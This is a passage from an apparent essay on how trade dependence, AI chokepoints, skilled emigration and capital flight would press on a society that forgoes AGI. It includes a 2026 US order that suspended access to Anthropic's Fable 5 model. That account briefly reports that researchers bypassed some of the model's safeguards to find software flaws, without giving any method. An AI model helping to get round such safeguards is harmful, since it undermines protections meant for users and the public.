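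The influence effect is the power a country has over a trading partner because it can stop the trade. In 1938 Bulgaria sold more than half of its exports to Germany, but these made up less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Germany could have done without Bulgarian tobacco, while Bulgaria had no other customer of that size. Hirschman thought the strength of this influence depended on how much the weaker partner gained from the trade, how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it, and how powerful the people who depended on it were. A grower who sells his whole crop to Germany will, without being asked, urge his own government to stay on good terms with Germany.

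Any trade that benefits a country gives it something to lose, even at ordinary prices. Germany often paid its neighbours more than the world price, and some readers took these favours to be the whole source of its leverage, but Hirschman denied that they were necessary.

Trade statistics are a poor guide to what a country would lose if trade stopped. Hirschman held that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could replace the lost purchases and sales. But as *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out, he and nearly everyone after him measured dependence by the volume of trade. A country might buy all its bananas from one neighbour and be able to find another seller within a week, yet have no replacement for a drug that makes up a tiny part of its imports.

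### The cost of ending trade

Economists now have a simple way to estimate the loss. It comes from *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (2012) by Costas Arkolakis, Andrés Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare, who showed that several quite different models of trade lead to the same formula. If λ is the share of a country's spending that goes on home goods, and ε is the trade elasticity, then ending all trade would cost the country a fraction of its real income equal to

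1 − λ^(1/ε).

The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch away from foreign goods. If ε is 5, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of imports reduces spending on them relative to home goods by about 5 per cent.

The formula follows from the simplest of the models. Let *p* be the price of home goods and *P* the cost of the mixed basket of home and foreign goods that people actually buy. Imports lower *P*, and the lower it is relative to *p*, the smaller the share of spending that goes to home goods: λ = (*P*/*p*)^ε, so *P*/*p* = λ^(1/ε). Without trade, people could buy only home goods, so the basket would cost *p* and their wages would buy only λ^(1/ε) of what they buy with trade.

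Suppose a small country spends 40 per cent of its income on home goods and a large one spends 98 per cent. With ε = 5, ending trade costs the small country about 17 per cent of its income and the large one about 0.4 per cent. The losses rise steeply if imports are hard to replace (a lower ε).

| Trade elasticity (ε) | Loss to the small country (λ = 0.4) | Loss to the large country (λ = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
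| 5 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 37% | 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 2% |

Now suppose the two countries trade only with each other, and the large one threatens to stop trading unless it gets a concession that the small one values at 10 per cent of its income. The small country does better by giving in. It cannot make a similar threat in return, because losing the trade would do the large country little harm.

In money terms, though, the two losses are much closer. If trade balances, the large economy is thirty times the size of the small one, so for every $17 the small country loses, the large one loses about $12. Two governments that cared only about these sums would bargain on nearly equal terms. The large country has the advantage because it spreads its loss over thirty times as much income. A 17 per cent cut means closed hospital wards and probably a new government, whereas an economy growing at 2 per cent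 a year makes up a 0.4 per cent loss in two or three months.

The formula treats all goods alike, but a country that could manage without most imports may still be badly hurt by losing one. A version of the formula with separate industries allows for this. Suppose a country spends 5 per cent of its income on medicines and buys nine-tenths of them abroad. If it could replace them as easily as most goods, with an elasticity of 5, losing the imports would cost it about 2 per cent of its income. If they were much harder to replace, with an elasticity of 0.5, the loss would be about 21 per cent.

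The formula also compares two settled states and leaves out the time in between. Factories take years to build, so the elasticity is much lower in the first months after a break than it will be later, and a government facing an ultimatum has to live through those months. The formula does not count inventions that would have come in with the trade, or the possibility that people would learn to make things for themselves. It also assumes that trade with everyone ends, which overstates the power of any single partner when others sell the same goods. Even a complete opening may bring only modest gains to a country that makes most of what it uses. Economists put Japan's gains after its ports opened in the 1850s, for example, below a tenth of national income.

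### Chokepoints

Hirschman mostly thought of trade as a relation between pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, looks at networks instead. Many networks of money, data and parts run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. The state can watch what passes through or deny access, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which the world's banks exchange payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

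The danger of a chokepoint is losing an input altogether, more than paying a higher price for it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the inputs to AI, Akimitsu observes that the inputs at most of AI's bottlenecks make up a small share of the final product's cost, so even a large price rise barely matters. He measures concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' market shares, which gives a score from near zero for many small sellers to 10,000 for a monopoly. Hirschman devised a version of this index for his 1945 book. The companies whose AI models people use score only about 1,150, well below the 1,800 at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000.

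The low score for models can mislead, because leverage depends more on which state has authority over the companies than on how many companies there are. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at more than 75 per cent. If the index were calculated by country, that share alone would add over 5,600 points.

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have turned these ideas into formal models. Their paper *A Framework for Geoeconomics* shows how a dominant country gains power by combining threats. Suppose a small country values its access to American banks at 3 per cent of its income and its access to American chips at another 3 per cent. It would refuse a demand that cost it 5 per cent if refusing meant losing only one of them, but agree if refusing meant losing both.

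*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* adds that this power grows disproportionately as a country nears control of the whole supply of an input. Applying the gains formula to a single input with an elasticity of 1 shows why. The effective price doubles if a supplier of half the input withdraws, rises tenfold if the supplier provided 90 per cent, and rises a hundredfold at 99 per cent. A buyer therefore becomes much safer by finding other sources for the last tenth of its supply, and can leave most of its trade as it was. But each country that protects itself this way also gives up some gains from trade, and if many do so without coordinating, they can leave the world poorer than it needs to be.

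### The Fable 5 cut-off

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can close a chokepoint in AI. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

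Americans lost access as well. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available. The government's stated reason was a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter, replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

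The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls. Users around the world could return to Fable 5 on 1 July, while Mythos 5 was at first available again only to a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

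In return, Anthropic added a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models before release. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports eighteen days offline and quotes Lutnick's final letter, which reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for reimposing it, and Anthropic's foreign customers had no part in the settlement.

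The order's legality is disputed. For years the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A court could still narrow the government's power, but the lawsuit did not restore anyone's access in June.

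The episode is strong evidence that a state can cut off access to a hub overnight, but much weaker evidence that it can make another state change its policy. Washington made its demands of an American company and asked nothing of France or Japan. Ballesteros cites reporting, in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, that the restriction on foreigners was just a quick legal way to force a wider pause. The harm was probably modest too, since users could turn to Anthropic's older models or to its competitors. In the gains formula, ε was fairly high. It would have been much lower for a user such as a bank defending itself against hackers if, as Leicht argues, no level of AI is good enough when a rival's is better.

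Europeans treated the Anthropic shutdown as a warning all the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the European Commission called it a further reason to strengthen the continent's technological sovereignty. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access by contract, backed by credible threats of its own. Their disagreement is partly about cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that keeping up with the best models costs 2 to 3.5 times as much every year as it did the year before. It concludes that most states can control how they run AI but cannot train the best models themselves.

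Firms had less reason to change. A researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* says that most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of independence. A firm that chooses a worse supplier bears the loss itself, while most of the benefit of a less vulnerable economy goes to others. If governments do not pay for that protection or require it, a country can become dependent through thousands of purchases that each make sense for the buyer.

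### What a society without AI would depend on

The eighteen days would not have affected a country that had forgone AI. Its hospitals and tax offices would not have used Fable 5, so no foreign official could have switched them off. In this respect, a society that uses no AI is safer than one that rents it from abroad, because it does not depend on the companies that supply it.

A society that forgoes AI would still buy things that AI had helped to make. Suppose that before AGI it spends 80 per cent of its income on home goods, and that cheap imports later reduce this to 40 per cent. With a trade elasticity of ε = 5, the cost of ending trade rises from about 4 per cent of its income to 17 per cent. The trade makes its people richer without their using the forbidden technology, so restraint becomes easier to bear, but its suppliers can also do it more harm by cutting off trade. Leicht expects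 such a country's exports to buy less and less, which would also increase its dependence because it would have to sell more of what it makes to pay for the same imports.

Imported goods give a supplier less leverage than services do, though, because a service stops as soon as the supplier withdraws it, while a warehouse of antibiotics may last a year. Ballesteros contrasts frontier AI with writing and printing, which no gatekeeper could easily take away. A drug with a known formula is more like printing, provided the society has kept a few factories open to make it, even at a loss. The most dangerous imports would be those that only AI could keep redesigning, such as vaccines against a fast-changing virus, and those that AI-run factories produced so cheaply that nobody else had kept the skill to make them.

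Some of the exposure would be hard to see. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) argues that trade shares may not reflect a country's risk from a partner, because they leave out the chains of suppliers behind each product. A restraining society that took care to buy its medicines from a friendly neutral country might still depend on American AI if that country's factories ran on it. The June order covered re-export of the models as well as direct export, and a government that wrote similar rules for goods could reach buyers it did not trade with directly.

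A society that forgoes a technology may have something to withhold in return. Dada proposes that middle powers pool what they control, including Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips and Norwegian energy, and bargain together for AI access. Societies that refuse AI could use the same assets to bargain for being left alone. How long those assets would keep their value is uncertain. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a worst case in which AGI ends the need for poorer regions' labour and markets, and their political leverage collapses. Only their land and natural resources would still matter, and the regions would be bypassed instead of exploited as they were by colonial powers.

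That would weaken a restraining society's bargaining position, but it might also make coercion pointless, since a government has little reason to threaten a distant country it wants nothing from. Demands would more likely come from companies looking for customers, and these could involve the very technologies the society forgoes. For example, a trade agreement might offer cheap medicines if the society's hospitals accepted foreign AI diagnosis. The large country would lose almost nothing by threatening to withhold the medicines. Whether the small one would agree depends on how its people weighed losing the medicines against giving up their rule, which a formula for income can't determine.

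### Do such threats work?

The record of economic sanctions suggests that governments can endure a great deal of economic pressure. The most widely used survey, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, counted 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914. Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only 5. He found that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the other 35.

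Pape's stricter count suits a peaceful order insofar as it excludes victories that armies won. But it is too strict in also excluding 6 cases mostly because they were trade disputes, since a demand to admit foreign AI services would be one too. Adding all 6 back would still raise the successes to only about a tenth of the total.

*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) suggests one reason trade pressure can fail. The paper sets out to model how pressure works through the target country's politics, and how that changes once the country reacts. Exporters who lose their market may lobby the government to give in, as Hirschman expected, but the government can also blame the foreign power for shortages and find new suppliers while public anger lasts. Forgoing a technology might be a good cause to rally around, particularly if people already saw the rule against it as part of who they were.

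Hirschman came to think that he had overstated the importance of unequal trade. In *Beyond asymmetry*, his 1978 review of his own book, he argued that a large country gives little attention to a small partner, while the small one thinks about the relationship constantly and works harder to escape it. This difference would help a society that forgoes a technology if its refusal bothered no one influential in the large country, but much less if an industry there wanted the market and could influence even one minister.

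The strongest objection to judging economic pressure by the sanctions record is that the record contains mostly threats that had already failed. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a government that expects to give in will do so before facing sanctions. If sixty of a hundred threats succeed at once, and ten of the other forty succeed after sanctions, the true success rate is 70 per cent, but counting only the sanctions gives 25 per cent. The record also omits bluffs that were ignored, which can make threats look more effective than they are. If the threatening country had dropped another hundred threats after they were ignored, the true rate would be 35 per cent.

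The Fable 5 episode may already have produced a standing threat of this kind. In testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government. At the government's request, OpenAI had released its next model first to partners whose names it shared with the government, two weeks after Anthropic received its order. An outsider cannot tell from this behaviour whether OpenAI complied out of fear or because it thought the request reasonable.

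Some trade disputes over food technology come closer to restraint. The European Union has banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones since the 1980s. The United States won a case against the ban at the World Trade Organization and in 1999 put punitive tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. Europe kept the ban, and the two sides later settled on a quota for untreated beef. Sri Lanka announced a ban on genetically modified food in 2001 but soon shelved it, and environmental groups blamed American threats of a trade complaint. The difference fits what the gains formula implies, since a large economy loses little from tariffs on a small share of its exports. Two cases prove little, however, and the sanctions surveys would include only the European one, where the pressure failed.

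To find out whether trade threats work out of public view or mostly fail, researchers would need to count the rules that governments dropped before adopting them. Ministry archives, once opened, would show which proposals to forgo a technology were abandoned in draft and whether officials gave a trading partner's displeasure as the reason. Researchers would need to compare countries whose voters cared about the technology to a similar degree but which differed in how much they relied on a single trading partner that had adopted it. If threats work out of public view, the more dependent countries should have abandoned many more drafts, with few public disputes. If coercion mostly fails, dependence should make little difference to which rules survived.

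## Whether losing skilled people matters once machines do the thinking

A society that forgoes a technology can stockpile medicines in case a supplier cuts it off, but not the people who know how to make them. If its neighbours have AGI, its chemists and engineers may leave for better pay, but the neighbours may also stop needing them because machines do the same work. How much the loss of skilled people would still weaken the society's restraint depends on what it loses with each departure and what its neighbours would gain.

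### What leaves with a skilled worker

When a surgeon emigrates, her country loses the operations she would have done, the tax she would have paid, the students she would have taught, and any clinic she might have opened or new technique she might have introduced. Small and poor countries lose the most. In their review *Brain drain or brain gain?*, Batista, Han and colleagues (2025) report that a third of the doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated, and that in many poorer and smaller countries between 10 and 50 per cent of the most highly skilled people leave.

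Some of the harm from losing skilled people can be measured. After a recession in Italy, a one-standard-deviation rise in emigration by young skilled people reduced the creation of new firms by 4.8 per cent. When eastern European countries joined the European Union and their graduates could work in the west, labour costs at home rose by 7 per cent and productivity fell by 6 per cent. These losses faded as firms adjusted, so even a large outflow may do only temporary damage if it does not keep growing.

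### What can make up for it

Docquier and Rapoport (2011), in *Globalization, Brain Drain and Development*, reviewed four decades of research and concluded that skilled emigration need not reduce a country's human capital, the skills and education of its workforce. The main reason is that the prospect of a job abroad persuades more people to study, and many of them never leave. If a fraction *p* of newly trained people emigrate, the country gains skilled people only if the number it trains grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *p*). Training has to grow by about 11 per cent to make up for 10 per cent leaving, double if half leave, and grow fivefold if 80 per cent leave, which few small countries could manage.

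The Philippines more than replaced the nurses it lost to the United States. Between 2000 and 2006 the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses, and 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there. Over the same years 113,775 people in the Philippines gained nursing licences. Many of them would have trained anyway, but a study that allowed for this found nine new licences for each additional nurse who left. Private colleges in the Philippines could add places quickly, and a country whose colleges could not do so could not expect the same result.

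Emigrants also send money home, which often pays for a younger relative's schooling, and some come back with new skills. When an African scientist trained in the United States returns, colleagues who never left publish 12 per cent more. But *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) found that only 26.6 per cent of Indian researchers who had worked abroad eventually went back.

These benefits can bring into a restraining society what it is trying to keep out. Batista and colleagues describe emigrants passing on the attitudes of the countries they move to. Men who had worked in more conservative Arab countries, for example, brought more conservative views about women back to Jordan. An engineer who returns after ten years in a society with AGI will know how to use it and will probably no longer see why anyone would refuse it. The prospect of emigrating also encourages study,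 but if the best jobs abroad are in AI, ambitious students will train for a profession that is illegal at home, and those who fail to get a visa will have a strong interest in changing the law.

Hospitals may be less vulnerable to emigration than they seem. One study of 53 African countries found that higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce their numbers at home, and found no evidence that it worsened infant mortality. Those countries could replace the people who left with others trained to the same standard. A society that forgoes AI could do the same, unless its young doctors came to think that only medicine with AI was worth practising.

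### How much output a society loses

A simple rule gives the approximate size of the direct loss. If employers pay workers roughly what they add to output, then

loss of output ≈ *s* × *f*,

where *s* is the share of national income that goes to skilled workers and *f* is the fraction of them who leave. If skilled workers earn 40 per cent of national income and 10 per cent of them leave, output falls by about 0.4 × 10, or 4 per cent. If they earn only 5 per cent of national income, the same departure costs 0.5 per cent.

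The rule works for small outflows but understates the loss from large ones. If half the skilled workers left a country where *s* is 0.4, the rule would give a loss of 20 per cent. The true figure would be nearer 29 per cent if other workers and machines were poor substitutes for them (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

The rule also measures the loss to the whole country, which is much larger than the loss to the people who stay. In the first example, the emigrants themselves used to earn the missing 4 per cent. In a standard model of production (the Cobb-Douglas function), those who stay lose only a little over 0.1 per cent of national income in wages and profits. The lost tax revenue costs them more. If the emigrants paid 40 per cent of their income in tax, and half of that paid for other people's schools and pensions, those who stay must find another 0.8 per cent of national income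 or accept worse services. In the closure argument, this burden makes each wave of departures prompt the next. Those who stay also lose the emigrants' teaching and inventions, and nobody has a reliable figure for that loss in a society of this kind.

### Why the loss falls on one side

AGI would lower *s* in the adopting society, because machines would do most of the work that skilled people now do. In the restraining society, people would still do that work, so *s* would stay about the same. Suppose *s* falls from 0.4 to 0.05 in the adopting society and stays at 0.4 in the restraining one. The restraining society would still lose 4 per cent of its output if a tenth of its skilled workers left. An adopting society that increased its skilled workforce by a tenth would gain only 0.5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent before AGI.

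A smaller share of income need not mean lower pay, however, if output grows enough. The average skilled wage is the skilled share of income multiplied by output and divided by the number of skilled workers. If that number stays the same and the share falls to an eighth of its former level, output must grow eightfold to keep the wage unchanged. At the 5 per cent annual growth of Leicht's example, that takes about 43 years. So if automation takes only a decade or two, skilled pay in the adopting society should fall, at least for a while, unless growth is much faster.

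Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect the price of talent to collapse. They argue that investors now compete for a single star researcher, but that anyone who can afford the computers will be able to run copies of an equally good AI. They quote a guess by the researcher Matthew Barnett, not a forecast from data, that there is about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045. They also mention an economic model in which wages fall sharply and later recover, because automation stalls while some tasks still need people. If that happened, the attraction of work abroad would seem to disappear and then return.

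Emigration of skilled people may well be worst before AGI arrives. While building and directing machines still takes skilled people, societies that adopt AI will value them more than ever and pay them accordingly. A country that renounced AI in those years could lose much of its technical workforce to neighbours that would have little use for those workers twenty years later.

### Whether adopting societies would want migrants

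Rich countries recruit foreign engineers mainly because they need the work done. Drago and Laine argue in a footnote that immigration will probably become rarer after AGI, since its main economic benefit disappears when people no longer do economically valuable work. They also expect governments to find it hard to extend a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to non-citizens. They think the result could resemble a caste system based on country of birth.

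AGI could reverse a government's incentive to admit skilled migrants. Suppose a foreign engineer today pays $20,000 a year more in tax than she receives in services. After AGI, she might earn very little and qualify for a basic income of $30,000, so admitting her would cost the government $30,000 a year instead of bringing in $20,000. Moving would be more attractive to her than it is today, because she would be moving for the income that comes with citizenship rather than a salary.

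Batista and colleagues note that some rich countries in the Middle East admit foreign workers on short renewable contracts that offer no path to citizenship. People still move to the Persian Gulf oil states that have this policy. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2026), in *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility*, used LinkedIn data to trace graduates of 1,504 universities and found that 5.2 per cent of those who moved abroad went to the United Arab Emirates, behind only the United States, Britain and Canada. The Gulf states admit foreigners because they need workers. A society that adopted AGI would have the same reason to guard its citizenship but much less reason to admit foreign workers.

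An adopting society might let people in even if it no longer needed their skills, since the cost could be trivial. If it had 300 million people and spent a third of its output on basic income, 100,000 newcomers would add about a hundredth of 1 per cent of output to its spending. For a restraining society of two million, losing those 100,000 people would mean losing a twentieth of the population. Sympathy for refugees or a wish to embarrass a rival could be enough to open the border. West Germany took in East Germans as fellow citizens whatever their skills.

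The kind of person who leaves would also change. High wages attract able people, but a basic income is worth the same to everyone, and good free hospitals are worth most to the sick and the old. If a tenth of every group left, output per head would hardly change, because there would be a tenth fewer workers and a tenth fewer people to support. But the restraining society would shrink, and it would be absorbed through the loss of the people who upheld its rule against the technology.

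If adopting societies kept their borders shut, the restraining society would keep its people without having to ban emigration, which it might not dare to do. But its discontented members would also stay, and would have to campaign to repeal the restrictions instead of leaving.

### What people supply besides thinking

The income-share rule counts only what the market pays for, but a society also needs other things from its members. Drago and Laine point out that governments care about people both because they bring in money and because they can help or threaten rulers through votes or revolt. AGI could remove the first reason long before the second. In a restraining society both would survive, and what people contribute as citizens would matter more, because restraint lasts only as long as they support it.

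Consent is the clearest of these contributions. People obey a ban more willingly when their friends do, and if the most committed families emigrated, the rest might conclude that the cause was lost. The effect on votes is harder to predict, because opponents of the ban who emigrate stay in touch with their families and may still have influence at home. Batista and colleagues cite research in Cape Verde that found more demand for better public services in areas with more emigrants. Emigrants who praise life with AGI could win more votes for repeal than they would have cast had they stayed.

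Soldiers matter even in peacetime, since a country that could not defend itself would depend on its neighbours' goodwill to stay at peace. A culture needs people to write its books, teach its language and run its festivals, often for little pay. A small language can lose its only publisher without any visible effect on national income.

The staff who enforce the restraint may be the hardest to spare. Finding a hidden data centre, or a forbidden model inside an imported machine, takes people who understand AI. If a country had 500 such people and 200 left, the effect on output would be too small to measure, but the country would have lost 40 per cent of the people who can enforce the rule. AI companies abroad would also most want to hire these people. A restraining society would probably have to pay its inspectors far above the usual civil service rate, or choose people so committed to the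 cause that salary hardly mattered.

### Where AI researchers have been moving

Countries compete more intensely for AI researchers than for any other profession, so these researchers' movements give some idea of what attracts skilled people. Most of the evidence is about the United States and China, both of which adopt new technologies.

Established researchers have tended to stay put. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Times Higher Education reported in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere.

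Carnegie China, a research centre, studied 10,280 researchers who had papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share working in China rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the share in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of the sample had taken their first degree in China, up 11 points, and that 69 per cent of these graduates now worked there, up from 57 per cent.

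Those figures imply that roughly half of China's gain came from training more researchers and half from keeping more of them. Chinese graduates working at home made up about 26 per cent of the sample in 2022 (46 per cent multiplied by 57 per cent) and about 39 per cent in 2025. If the proportion who stayed had not changed, the 2025 figure would have been about 32 per cent. Very little of the gain came from attracting foreigners. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative grants over the past two years, evidently without much success.

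Net arrivals of AI authors and inventors in the United States fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a twelve-month rolling average and excludes China. India had the largest net loss, at 16.9. These numbers are small beside the 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States and 50,460 in India. If the averages are monthly, India was losing about 0.4 per cent of its pool a year, far below the 10 per cent in the example above, although the net figure leaves out people who left and were replaced.

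Immigration rules clearly matter. Nursing enrolment in the Philippines rose and fell with the number of American visas, which is better evidence than surveys, because stated intentions are a poor guide to what people do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites a survey in which 60 per cent of AI PhDs working in the United States without citizenship reported significant immigration difficulties, and many said these made them more likely to leave. RIETI's *China in Transition* describes a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature* in which about 75 per cent of some 1,600 researchers in the United States said they were considering leaving, yet more AI researchers arrived in the country than left that year.

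Pay and the quality of the work are harder to separate. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie China study, credits a strong domestic industry, with firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and salaries that have come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. Sheehan puts more weight on the work, saying in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the United States, but by 2025 China had plenty of opportunities at the forefront.

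Access to computing power is the hardest attraction to assess, because the companies with the most chips also tend to pay the most and do the most advanced research. China's experience suggests it is not decisive, because the proportion of Chinese graduates who stayed rose while the United States was restricting China's supply of advanced chips. But entering the United States also became harder, which may have kept people in China who would have preferred better hardware.

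China's example is little reassurance to a society that forgoes a technology, because China kept its researchers by giving them work at home that they would otherwise have gone abroad to do. A country that had forgone AI could not do this for its AI researchers, and might not want to keep them. It would have more trouble with related professions. Statisticians, chip designers and medical researchers would be free to work there, but would know that colleagues abroad had far better tools.

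### What would settle the question

The best test is whether foreign recruitment in a profession falls after machines take over most of its work. Programming is the most likely candidate, and nursing is a good comparison because so much of it is physical. The two should be compared within one country, since a change in immigration politics would affect both. If AI makes foreign talent less valuable, employers in countries that adopt it should sponsor fewer foreign programmers relative to nurses, programmers' pay should fall behind nurses' pay, and fewer programmers should leave countries such as India. If programmers' pay and visas hold up even when machines write nearly all the code, talent is still worth recruiting from abroad, and a society that forgoes AI would have to expect no less emigration of skilled people than before.

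That comparison would not show whether people would move for public benefits once wages had stopped attracting them. To find out, researchers would need to compare adopting countries that give new arrivals a share of the gains from AI against those that reserve the gains for citizens. If applications from people without a job offer rose much faster in the first group, the attraction would have shifted from wages to benefits. The number of those applications that governments approved would show how open those countries were in practice.

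## Capital flight and the relocation of firms

A society with AGI may turn away foreign engineers, but it has good reason to welcome foreign savings, which would help pay for its data centres and power stations. Savers in a society that forbids AGI have a reason to invest there, because a profitable technology raises the return on the buildings and machines that use it, and these savers cannot earn that return at home.

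Firms differ in how easily they can move abroad. A company that makes the forbidden technology has to move or close. A carmaker that only wants to use it can stay for years, though it will probably build its next factory abroad. A bakery or a dental practice has to stay near its customers.

### Who loses when savings leave

Suppose capital earns 4 per cent a year at home and 12 per cent abroad, after the cost of replacing the 5 per cent of buildings and machines that wear out each year. If owners cared only about returns, they would withdraw money until capital at home became scarce enough to earn 12 per cent as well. In a Cobb-Douglas model where a third of income goes to capital, the country would by then have lost 61 per cent of its capital, and output and wages would each have fallen by 27 per cent. Owners can withdraw money even from buildings that can't be moved, by no longer repairing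 them. If nobody replaced anything, the country's capital would shrink that far in about nineteen years. The model overstates the loss, because most people keep much of their savings in their own country even when foreign returns are higher.

Owners who invest abroad can earn more, and the effect on their government's revenue depends on where they live and whether they declare the income. A saver with $1 million who pays 30 per cent tax on investment income might earn $40,000 a year at home, of which the government would collect $12,000. If he invested the money abroad but stayed and declared the income, he might earn $120,000 and the government would collect $36,000. If he moved away with the money or hid it, the government would collect nothing.

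Capital may come to matter more than talent, because engineers who leave take skills that machines abroad are making less valuable, while savers who leave take a claim on those machines. Over twenty-five years, $1 million grows to $2.7 million at 4 per cent a year and to $17 million at 12 per cent. Wages would still provide most of a restraining society's tax revenue at first, but the savers' foreign income would grow much faster.

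A government could therefore let savings go abroad and tax the returns, much as Norway gets part of its income from foreign shares bought with oil money. The society would then earn income from AGI without using it. But this would be a mild form of absorption by dependence, because its pensions would rely on the success of foreign AI companies. Pensioners might also reasonably ask why firms at home may not do what their savings pay for abroad.

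### How high an exit tax would have to be

A government that wants savings to stay could tax them once, as they leave. The saver compares what she would have after *n* years at home, 1.04ⁿ for each dollar, with what she would have abroad after paying a tax at rate *t*, which is (1 − *t*) × 1.12ⁿ. She stays if the first is at least as large, so the tax must be at least

*t* = 1 − (1.04/1.12)ⁿ.

| Years until she needs the money | $100 kept at home | $100 sent abroad untaxed | Tax needed to hold it |
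|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $104 | $112 | 7% |
| 5 | $122 | $176 | 31% |
| 10 | $148 | $311 | 52% |
| 25 | $267 | $1,700 | 84% |

No single rate of tax on moving money abroad deters everyone. A 20 per cent tax deters people who need their money within three years, but not those saving for longer, such as young workers with pensions. A saver who plans to move her money out at some point gains nothing by waiting, because she pays the same rate later and earns less in the meantime. If she expects the rate to rise, she will move it sooner, so if a parliament debated a 52 per cent tax for six months, most of the money would leave before the tax took effect.

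The required tax rate is lower if the gap in returns is partly a reward for risk, or if returns abroad fall as more money arrives. If cautious savers valued the foreign 12 per cent like a safe 8 per cent, the ten-year tax would fall from 52 to 31 per cent. A yearly levy of about 7 per cent on wealth held abroad would cancel the gap for every saver, whatever her plans. But the government would have to know what its residents own abroad, and only foreign banks and tax offices could reliably provide that information.

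In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, Malaysia used an exit tax for the usual purpose of discouraging short-term speculation. The government took 30 per cent of foreign investors' money withdrawn within seven months of arrival and nothing after a year. A society that forgoes a technology would need the opposite schedule, with the highest rate on the money invested longest.

### How well capital controls hold

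An exit tax is one kind of capital control, a rule that limits or taxes the movement of money across a border. Other controls require a permit or forbid transfers outright. Economists have mostly studied whether controls make crises less likely. *Capital Controls* (Erten, Korinek and Ocampo, 2021) reviews how well controls reduce financial fragility and stabilize the economy, which is a different task from keeping savings in the country for generations.

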